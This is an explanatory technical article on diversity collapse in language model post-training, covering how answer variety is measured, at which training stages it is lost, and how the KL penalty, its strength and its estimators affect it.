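# Remedies for diversity collapse in language model post-training: KL penalties, reward mixing, early stopping, temperature and nucleus sampling

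## What diversity collapse is and how it is measured

Diversity collapse is the loss of variety among a language model's answers to the same prompt after post-training. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, which yields a base model that continues text but does little else reliably. Post-training covers all later changes to its weights, which are meant to make it follow instructions, please human raters or solve problems. The post-trained model is far more useful than the base model, but its answers are usually more repetitive.

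West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, gave the prompt "Generate a random integer, uniformly between 0 and 10 (inclusive)" to the base version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and to four post-trained versions of it, collecting 1,500 valid answers from each. The base model's answers covered the range fairly evenly, with 7 a little ahead. Post-training made this lean towards 7 much stronger, and Meta's own post-trained version answered 7 most of the time. On a standard measure of distance from an even spread, the post-trained versions scored roughly ten times worse than the base model, or more.

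Diversity collapse matters less for random numbers, which people can get elsewhere, but it also affects stories. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model then labelled each story by genre, location, main character's name and five other attributes. The labels varied substantially less after post-training.

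### From logits to whole answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the gap between their logits. A gap of 1 gives the token with the higher logit odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 14 gives it odds of more than a million to one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps of that size in OpenAI's gpt-4o on some prompts that asked for a random draw from a stated distribution. When they asked the same model 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls.

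To produce an answer, the sampler draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_(T−1))

The policy, written π, is the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a modest sharpening at each token can make whole answers nearly identical. If the most likely token has probability 0.9 at each of twenty steps, the model produces the sentence made of those tokens 12% of the time. At 0.99, it produces that sentence 82% of the time.

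Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an early account of diversity collapse, compares how two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the post-trained text-davinci-002, answer the question of whether bugs are real. After text-davinci-002 produced its first line break, the chance that it would continue with the exact words "There is no" was over 50%. The essay's original title attributed the collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this, explaining that OpenAI had trained the model by another method that used the same feedback data. This mistake is easy to make because developers run several kinds of training one after another.

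### What each training stage optimises

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model's weights to maximise the log-probability of the tokens in those answers. This is the pretraining objective applied to different text. A model that fitted it perfectly would produce answers as varied as the examples.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Human raters compare two answers to a prompt, and the network learns a score r such that

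P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the Bradley–Terry model as part of the recipe that popularised RLHF. Under this model, an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons.

The policy then trains against that score. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers from the policy and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, in small steps. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, give the quantity that PPO maximises in a typical set-up:

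reward = r(x, y) − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from it, and beta (0.05 in this setup) controls how strongly that drift is penalized. Without the KL penalty, the best possible policy gives the top-scoring answer every time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs but skips the reward model and the sampling. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimises

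−log σ( beta × [ log(π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)) − log(π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)) ] )

It raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's, measuring each change from the reference model π_ref.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program, which might check the final number in a mathematics problem or run tests on code. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each prompt, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. Some developers keep the KL penalty at this stage, and others drop it. A plain right-or-wrong reward is the same for every correct answer, whether the method is usual or unusual, so it does not encourage the policy to keep using both.

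### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution p spreads its probability. KL divergence measures how far p lies from another distribution q:

H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Suppose a reference model, when asked for a metaphor about time, picks "river" half the time and "thief" the other half. After training, the policy picks "river" 90% of the time and "thief" 10%. Using natural logarithms, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. The exponential of entropy is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of answers, which falls from 2 to 1.38. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37.

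The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Putting the reference first gives 0.51 for the same pair. If the policy's probability of "thief" falls to zero, the divergence is infinite with the reference first but only 0.69 with the policy first. The RLHF penalty puts the policy first, so it stays finite and fairly small even when the policy drops an answer completely.

### Measuring variety in a sample of answers

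A real prompt has far too many possible answers to sum the entropy over all of them, so researchers sample some answers and measure the diversity of those. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and applied three measures, which later work has largely kept.

Distinct n-grams is the oldest of the three. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the original version divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. That penalises length. Draw words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000: a passage of 100 words will contain about 95 different ones and score 0.95, while a passage of 1,000 words will contain about 632 and score 0.63, though both are equally random. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposed expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which divides by the number of different items that random drawing would produce:

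EAD = N / ( V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

N is the number of different items, C is the total number of items, and V is the vocabulary size. Both passages now score 1, but EAD still measures only variety in wording.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. A separate network, often Sentence-BERT, turns each answer into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers, so it is 0 when the answers are all alike.

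NLI diversity uses a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A set of answers scores higher when its members contradict each other more and entail each other less. Two essays on the same topic in the same tone may have similar embeddings even though they disagree, and this measure can detect the disagreement.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took their idea from ecology, where the exponential of entropy gives the effective number of species in a population. Their score needs no species labels. It starts from a table K of similarities between every pair of n answers, with 1 for identical and 0 for wholly unlike, and takes the eigenvalues λ of K/n:

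Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The score is n if all n answers are completely different and 1 if they are all identical. A set of 90 copies of a river metaphor and 10 copies of a thief metaphor scores 1.38 if the two metaphors have zero similarity, the same effective number as in the two-outcome calculation. The score is only as reliable as the similarities in the table, which usually come from embeddings.

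For tasks with checkable answers researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability p and the draws are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.1 on each attempt, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen independent attempts. Collapse shows up when pass@k is averaged over problems. If one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 16, the first model's average rises to almost 100%, while the second's stays at 50%.

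### Different wording, same approach

Suppose three solutions find the least value of x² − 4x + 7. The first rewrites the expression as (x − 2)² + 3 and reads off 3. The second does the same in three chatty sentences, with the terms in a different order. The third sets the derivative 2x − 4 to zero, finds x = 2 and substitutes it back to get 3. A mathematician would count two approaches, since the first two solutions both complete the square, but a measure of wording may well rate those two as the most different.

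*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes surface-level from approach-level diversity. Surface-level diversity covers differences in wording, notation and layout. Approach-level diversity means that correct solutions differ in the mathematical tools they use, in how they set the problem up, or in the viewpoint they take, such as coordinates or classical geometry. Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees judged 80 pairs of correct solutions, two annotators to a pair, and agreed on 80% of the pairs. The standard measures did not reliably separate the two kinds of diversity. In one case, two solutions used the same discriminant argument with different algebra, while a third used another method in similar notation. Both word overlap and embedding distance rated the two discriminant solutions as more different than the pair with similar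 notation.

The trouble seems to have two causes. First, correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their method, because they all restate the conditions and format the answer. The median word overlap was 61%. Second, rewording changes the scores a lot. When Lee and colleagues made small local changes to phrasing or notation, pairs with the same approach ended up further apart than pairs with different approaches. In mathematics, rewording affects even embeddings, which are supposed to be immune to it.

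The team instead had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach, and its groupings agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs. They then calculated the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, GRPO training lowered that number from 2.30 to 1.79. Over the same training, pass@32 on a set of olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%. A rising pass@k therefore doesn't prove that a model has kept its range of methods. The counts depend on a language model's judgement and cover only small models and one subject, although a second judge from another company led to the same conclusions.

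The same divide appears in creative writing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from its base version to its final reasoning version. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so post-training made the stories look more varied by the first measure and less varied by the second. Some of the rise in EAD may only mean that the base model repeated itself at the low temperature used in the study, but that repetition would not easily explain the fall in embedding distance.

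### What to count, and against what

Random strings of tokens would score very well on most of these measures. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that only variety among acceptable answers matters, and they call it effective semantic diversity. For programs, they count the distinct behaviours among those that run without error and divide by the number of samples. Models trained on preferences scored higher than base and SFT models on this measure, reversing the usual ranking, because many more of their programs worked. Among the valid programs alone, the preference-trained models were still less varied. Which of these two results matters more depends on whether the user can easily discard bad answers.

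Base models are also hard to compare with post-trained models, because they do not follow instructions and so need a different prompt. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B complete a plain sentence offering a metaphor about time, and it compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, 87% of the same model's metaphors compared time to a river. The apparent loss of diversity from post-training therefore depends partly on the base model's prompt and the sampling settings.

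Variety across prompts is separate from variety within a prompt, and Kirk and colleagues measure it by pooling one answer from each of many prompts. A model that gives each prompt its own fixed, apt reply would do well on this test despite having collapsed completely within each prompt. Conversely, a model might vary its ideas among answers to the same story prompt but give every story the same tone and moral.

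A third issue is similarity between the outputs of different models. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper, collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported that they fell into two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes that example and argues that the earlier paper tested for homogeneity against too weak a baseline. Models can also each collapse onto a narrow set of answers without agreeing with one another. When Jang and colleagues asked five other model families for a number from 1 to 100, the families' most common answers were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

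Diversity collapse differs from "model collapse", in which rarer kinds of text disappear as developers train each new model on text generated by earlier ones. Diversity collapse can happen after a single round of training on human preferences. The two may compound, since a model trained on a repetitive model's output tends to become repetitive too. Many papers also call diversity collapse "mode collapse", a term from research on image generators.

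### Where the remedies act

The usual remedies intervene at different points between the training data and the finished answer:

- The KL penalty changes the objective, by making drift from the reference model costly. Most of the corrections that researchers have proposed since 2025 also work on the objective.
- Reward mixing changes the reward, by adding other signals to the score that the policy chases.
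- Early stopping changes the length of training and leaves both objective and reward as they were.
- Temperature and nucleus sampling change only the sampling. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Neither touches the weights, so anyone who controls the sampler can use them on a finished model.

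## How much variety is lost, and at which training stage

To find where a model loses variety, researchers sample answers from the versions saved after each training stage and compare the answers' diversity scores. Kirk and colleagues made the first controlled comparison of this kind, between SFT and RLHF.

### SFT against RLHF on summaries

The experiments used LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, trained to summarise Reddit posts. The SFT model was trained on about 120,000 posts with summaries. RLHF used PPO and a reward model trained on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries. The experiments also tested best-of-16, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing any weights. Because best-of-16 uses the same reward model as RLHF but no reinforcement learning, it helps separate the effects of the reward model from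 those of reinforcement learning.

Kirk and colleagues sampled the summaries at temperature 1, which leaves each model's probabilities unchanged. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied than the SFT model's, both in wording and in embedding distance. The two models didn't differ meaningfully in NLI diversity, so the RLHF model's summaries didn't contradict each other any less than the SFT model's did.

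Across posts, the gap was much smaller. SFT summaries were still slightly more diverse than RLHF summaries, and best-of-16 matched or beat SFT on wording and embedding distance. Selecting summaries with the reward model therefore doesn't by itself make summaries of different posts alike, so PPO must contribute to the similarity. Best-of-16 is a mild form of selection, though, since it can only choose among 16 summaries the SFT model has already written.

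Five sizes of OPT, another Meta model, showed the same pattern, but a set of instruction-following models did not. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures suit short texts and that the RLHF models' longer answers distorted the results. Even so, the evidence for the finding comes from summarisation. They also found that a larger beta did not restore the variety. Their diversity comparison starts from the SFT model and includes no base model, so it cannot show how much variety SFT had already removed.

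### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues could measure that loss because Olmo 3's developers released the base model and a checkpoint from each later training stage. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. For most tasks, they used 500 prompts with 16 answers to each.

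The checkpoints come from three training routes. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data comes from a wider range of sources. Both routes continue with DPO and then RLVR. The RL-Zero models are trained from the base model with RLVR alone. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

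| Route | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The base model's 16 answers amounted on average to about 3.4 different ones, as measured by the Vendi score, compared with about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models.

Individual tasks differ widely from the averages. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the Instruct route lost 8% of its variety at SFT and 48% at DPO. On PRISM, which covers contested values, it lost 65% at SFT and 11% at DPO. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, it regained 21% at DPO and then lost 37% at RLVR.

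The Instruct row also needs care because Instruct training started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had already lost most of its variety, with only 38% of the base model's diversity left. A second round of SFT, on broader data, raised the figure to 62%, and the next two stages lowered it to 39% and then 34%.

That would be odd if SFT always narrowed a model, but it doesn't. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured diversity by the chance that two independent answers to a prompt coincide:

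C(p) = Σ p_i²

For an even choice between two metaphors C is 0.5, and for a 90–10 split it is 0.82. They proved that the gap between a model and its target obeys

|C(target) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

SFT trains a model to reduce the divergence on the right, so a model that fits its examples closely can't be much more repetitive than they are. In their experiments, four small instruction-tuned models were trained on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before SFT, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents did, at the median. With enough training data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human programmers and others less varied, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level.

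Much of the 62% loss of variety in the Think models probably comes from the data, since all the examples came from two related teacher models, which may well give similar answers.

Before RLVR began, the Think route had fallen to 34% of the base model's diversity and the Instruct route to 39%, so a remedy that acts only during reinforcement learning comes too late to prevent that loss. A KL penalty that uses the model at that point as its reference would penalize the policy for moving away from a distribution that had already collapsed. Recovering the diversity would require something else, such as a reward for unusual answers or a return to the SFT data.

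### What the Olmo comparison leaves open

The stages differ in more than the training method. Going from Think SFT to Instruct SFT changes the examples, the starting weights and the answer format at once, and DPO always follows SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the data, which is plausible, but they trained no models of their own to test this explanation. No run isolated the effect of the KL penalty either, because the developers left it out of RLVR on all three routes.

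RL-Zero's 93% is also less impressive than it looks, because most of these models barely changed, and a training run that changes little will keep most of the variety it started with. A language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, and their accuracy on GSM8K was 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

The sampling settings also complicate the comparison. Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and a nucleus threshold of 0.95 for every model, and both settings narrow the output. Dividing logits by 0.6 raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1.67. If a base model's odds for one word over another are 2 to 1, they become about 3 to 1, and both words remain possible. If a post-trained model's odds are 9 to 1, they become about 39 to 1. The likelier word then has 97.5% of the probability, which is over the threshold,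 so nucleus sampling removes the other word, even though its original probability was 10%. In this example, the measured gap between the models is larger than the gap in their probabilities.

Karouzos and colleagues checked other settings in an appendix, but only for the base model. Its average embedding distance was 0.368 at its recommended temperature of 1 and threshold of 0.7, and 0.323 at the study's settings. They conclude that this 11% drop is too small to explain a 62% loss. That's fair for the base model, but a threshold of 0.7 is itself quite restrictive, and they didn't check the post-trained models at other settings. The percentages in the table are best read as losses at one fairly conservative setting. The settings are unlikely to account for all of the loss, since Kirk and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and still found a large gap.

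They also tested whether reasoning first caused the loss of diversity, by making the Think models answer with an empty reasoning section. They report no recovery of diversity, and there was little or none on most tasks. But on the three summarisation tasks, their own diversity scores rose by 80% to 140%. Much of that rise may have come from bad summaries. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the share of summaries judged better than the reference fell from 98% to 50%.

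### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer right ones

Some loss of variety is harmless. There are many ways to get a problem wrong, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will give more uniform answers. For the tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore computed embedding distance twice, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If training only removed errors, the distance among correct answers would stay the same, so any fall in it means that the correct answers themselves became less varied.

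The next table applies this to the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the drop in variety among correct answers by the drop among all answers. MATH is a set of competition math problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. MBPP and HumanEval ask for short Python programs.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Real narrowing |
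|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH (algebra) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH (geometry) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was among broken programs, while on IFEval nearly all of it was among acceptable answers. The IFEval result makes sense because answers with very different content can satisfy an instruction such as a word limit.

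Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat lower shares in their discussion, such as 83% for IFEval and 57% to 64% for mathematics, but only their MBPP figure really conflicts with their scores. They describe 38% of the MBPP loss as real narrowing, whereas their scores give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. The discussion may have swapped the share for narrowing with the share for the removal of errors, which is 38% in the Instruct scores.

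These shares are rough. A problem counts towards the score among correct answers only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, so the base model's average leaves out problems that it rarely solves but the trained models solve easily. Some of the narrowing in those rows may also be in style, since Lee and colleagues found that rewording alone can shift embedding scores for mathematics. The absolute amounts are small too. The base model's correct answers to GSM8K had little variety to lose, with a Vendi score of only 1.7.

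RL-Zero's average hides a drop in variety among one variant's correct programs. This variant, which trained for longer on code, wrote a correct HumanEval program about two times in three. Its answers as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's, but its correct programs scored 0.07, against 0.12 for the base model's. Rewards for passing tests may therefore narrow the range of working solutions even without SFT or DPO, although the comparison is shaky because the base model solved so few of these problems.

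### The case for narrowing

Post-training is supposed to make some answers rare. Users want the right dose of a medicine every time they ask, and the finished Olmo models were both better and more uniform on most tasks. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists diversity collapse among RLHF's problems but notes that it can help in some cases and harm in others, which makes it hard to fix.

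Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, suggest that collapse might even be good for safety. Their argument depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Pretraining minimises KL(human ‖ model), which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to something people write. It penalises a model much less for giving some probability to text no person would write, so base models produce some. If human approval stands in for how likely a person would be to write the text, RLHF behaves more like minimising KL(model ‖ human), which penalises text no person would write but allows the model to drop things that people do write.

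This matters for the use Hubinger and colleagues have in mind, which is to have a powerful model predict what careful human researchers would write, and then to rely on the predictions. Text that no human would produce could be dangerous there, and they suggest that a collapsed model might produce less of it. They also worry that collapse is a sign of other, less welcome differences between RLHF models and plain predictors.

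The argument supports removing only text that no person would write. A collapsed model also loses unusual things that people do write, which is an error if the model is supposed to predict people.

### Where the loss does harm

The conflict between quality and variety is clearest in stories. On creative writing prompts, the base model's Vendi score was 6.9, and the finished Think and Instruct models both scored 2.6. But the judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time. It compared stories in pairs, so its preferences could not reflect that the next fifteen stories would be much the same. The post-trained model is better for a reader who wants one story, but may not be for a teacher who wants thirty different ones.

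Repeated sampling is less useful after post-training for a similar reason. Majority voting samples many answers and returns the most common one, which helps if the attempts go wrong in different ways. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4. Think was still more accurate without voting, with 93% of its single answers correct, than the base model was with voting, at 80%.

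A fairer test compares models with equal accuracy. On MATH algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were each right about 49% of the time on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting improved its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. Its pass@16 was also higher, at 79% compared with 68%. This is only one pair of models, and Think was used in a mode it was not trained for, but the result is consistent with varied attempts being more useful.

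Voting lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, where a model can settle on the popular misconception. Karouzos and colleagues also blame collapse for this drop, but collapse can't be the whole explanation, because voting lowered the base model's accuracy there too.

A single standard answer is hardest to defend on questions about values. On PRISM, the embedding distance between answers fell by 78% in both finished models. The drop alone doesn't show that any viewpoint disappeared, since sixteen answers could all present the same balanced range of views in similar words.

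In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to choose the same side each time in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. They used SFT on three models, DPO on one of them and RLHF on another. The trained viewpoint came to dominate even on topics absent from the training data, and under SFT this happened within a small fraction of the first epoch. With more training, the models also became worse at arguing for or choosing the other side when explicitly told to.

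Such one-sided training is harsher than what developers normally do, so the experiment shows what the methods can do to a model but is weak evidence of how far ordinary post-training goes. It does suggest that having a narrow range of default answers and being unable to give other answers on request are separate problems. Most of the failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. When Dierking and colleagues trained the models further on just that recognition task, much of the lost ability returned, while the default answers mostly stayed the same.

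## The KL penalty and what its strength buys

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) traces the KL penalty's use in sequence models to a 2017 method for training a model on a new reward with reinforcement learning. The method aimed to preserve what the model had learned from data and to keep its samples varied. In RLHF, the penalty also discourages the policy from drifting into text that exploits errors in the reward model. A policy that stays close to a varied reference model should stay varied too. A larger penalty coefficient, beta, keeps the policy closer to the reference but reduces the reward it earns.

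### The objective and its best policy

For a single prompt, the policy π should maximise its average reward minus beta times its KL divergence from the reference model:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) R(y) − beta × Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The best policy has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / beta) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / beta) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

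R(y) = beta × log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + beta × log Z

Substituting this for R(y) in the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = beta × log Z − beta × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2. At beta 1, the three products are 0.5 × exp(0.8) = 1.11, 0.3 × exp(1.0) = 0.82 and 0.2 × exp(0.2) = 0.24. Dividing each by their sum, 2.17, gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11. The table shows how these probabilities change as beta falls, along with the effective number of answers, which is again the exponential of entropy.

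| Policy | A | B | C | Effective answers | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Optimum at beta 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 2.60 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Optimum at beta 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Optimum at beta 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 raises the reward by about 0.16 and reduces the effective number of answers by one. Lowering it again to 0.01 adds only 0.04 more reward and removes all the remaining variety. Answer A, which is nearly as good as B, drops from 18% to about zero.

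Beta has such a strong effect because it sits inside an exponential. The odds of B against A at the optimum are

π*(B) / π*(A) = ( π_ref(B) / π_ref(A) ) × exp( (R(B) − R(A)) / beta )

B's reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies its odds by 1.2 when beta is 1, by 7.4 when beta is 0.1, and by 485 million when beta is 0.01. Only the ratio of the reward gap to beta matters, so a value of beta means little without the scale of the rewards. At the beta of 0.05 that Kirk and colleagues used, a one-point advantage also multiplies an answer's odds by 485 million, though raters should prefer that answer only 73% of the time. Training can therefore find the exact optimum and still produce a collapsed model.

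### The penalty as a Bayesian update

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by a likelihood and rescales the result. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) presents this interpretation, citing a 2022 paper by Korbak and colleagues. The reference model is the prior. The factor exp(R(y) / beta) acts as the likelihood, treating the reward as evidence that an answer is good, and π* is the posterior. Nobody can sample directly from π*, because computing Z would mean scoring every possible answer. Training therefore fits a policy π to π* by reducing KL(π ‖ π*), which statisticians call variational inference.

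On this reading, beta sets how heavily the reward counts as evidence. Since exp(R / 0.1) equals exp(R) to the tenth power, training at beta 0.1 amounts to updating ten times on the same reward, and training at beta 0.01 amounts to updating a hundred times. Counting the same evidence that many times makes the policy much more concentrated on high-reward outputs than a single update would.

Without the penalty, the objective contains no prior, and the policy maximises it by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. If several answers tie exactly for the highest score, any split between them does equally well. A collapsed policy may therefore be a sign that the optimiser worked well. Korbak and colleagues conclude that plain reward maximisation is the wrong objective for a model that is supposed to represent a distribution over texts.

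The argument is a good reason to have some penalty, but it doesn't help a developer choose beta. Beta determines how often the model gives each answer. Preference data showing that raters choose B over A 55% of the time don't establish how often the model should give each one.

### Estimating the penalty from sampled text

Since no one can sum over every possible answer, training code estimates the KL divergence from answers that the policy has sampled. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for each sampled token:

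K1_t = log( π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) )

Adding these up over an answer gives the log-ratio for the whole answer, and the average over many answers is the KL divergence. If the policy picks "river" 90% of the time and "thief" 10%, and the reference model picks each half the time, K1 is 0.59 for "river" and −1.61 for "thief". Weighted by the policy's probabilities, these average to 0.37, which is the correct divergence. A single estimate can be well off, though, and can even be negative, which a KL divergence never is.

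K3, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, reduces this noise. With r_t as the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's,

K3_t = r_t − 1 − log r_t

The last term is K1. The added r_t − 1 averages zero, so it doesn't change the expected value. In the example, K3 is 0.14 for "river" and 2.39 for "thief", and the average is again 0.37. K3 is never negative, and the added term cancels much of K1's noise while the policy is close to the reference. At the amount of drift in this example, K1 and K3 are about equally noisy.

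Developers must also decide where to put the KL estimate, because its placement changes the gradient. Early RLHF with PPO subtracted it from the reward as a constant, with no gradient flowing through it. GRPO made it common to add the estimate to the loss instead, where the software differentiates it. A change in the weights can change the average log-ratio by changing the ratios of the sampled answers or by changing how often the policy samples each answer. Differentiating the estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward captures only the second.

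For K1, the change in the ratios averages exactly zero because probabilities must add up to 1. K1 therefore gives the correct gradient when placed in the reward, but in the loss it adds only noise and no penalty. K3 gives an incorrect gradient in either place. Shah and colleagues worked out the gradient for each combination, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics at betas from 0.05 to 1.

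| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The correct one | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | The correct one plus an error that pushes the policy away from the reference | Accuracy collapsed, fully or partly, at every beta |
| K3 in the loss | That of KL(reference ‖ policy), token by token | Stable |

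K3 in the loss, the usual GRPO setting, puts the reference first in the KL divergence, which heavily penalizes dropping an answer. It should therefore preserve more variety than K1 in the reward, and measurements by Shah and colleagues suggest that it does. As Qwen2.5-7B trained, its entropy on mathematics and biology questions stayed higher with K3 in the loss than with K1 in the reward. The study didn't measure how much the answers themselves differed.

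The protection also has a practical limit, because the code computes the penalty only on tokens that the policy samples. If the probability of "thief" falls to 0.1%, the policy samples it about once in a thousand draws, and r_t is then 500. The correction is right on average, but it is rare and very large when it occurs.

At beta 0.05, K1 in the reward was more accurate than K3 in the loss. The average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. K3 in both the reward and the loss, which also gives the correct gradient, was more accurate than K3 in the loss alone too. Shah and colleagues recommend correct gradients as the default for stability and generalisation. Given the entropy results, a developer who cares mainly about variety has less reason to follow that advice.

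With either of the stable versions, a stronger penalty lowered accuracy. When the same team trained a smaller Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best. The penalty did help when the copy of the model generating answers lagged several updates behind the copy being trained, an arrangement that speeds up large runs. In that setup, a beta of only 0.005 kept training stable, while runs without a penalty became unstable.

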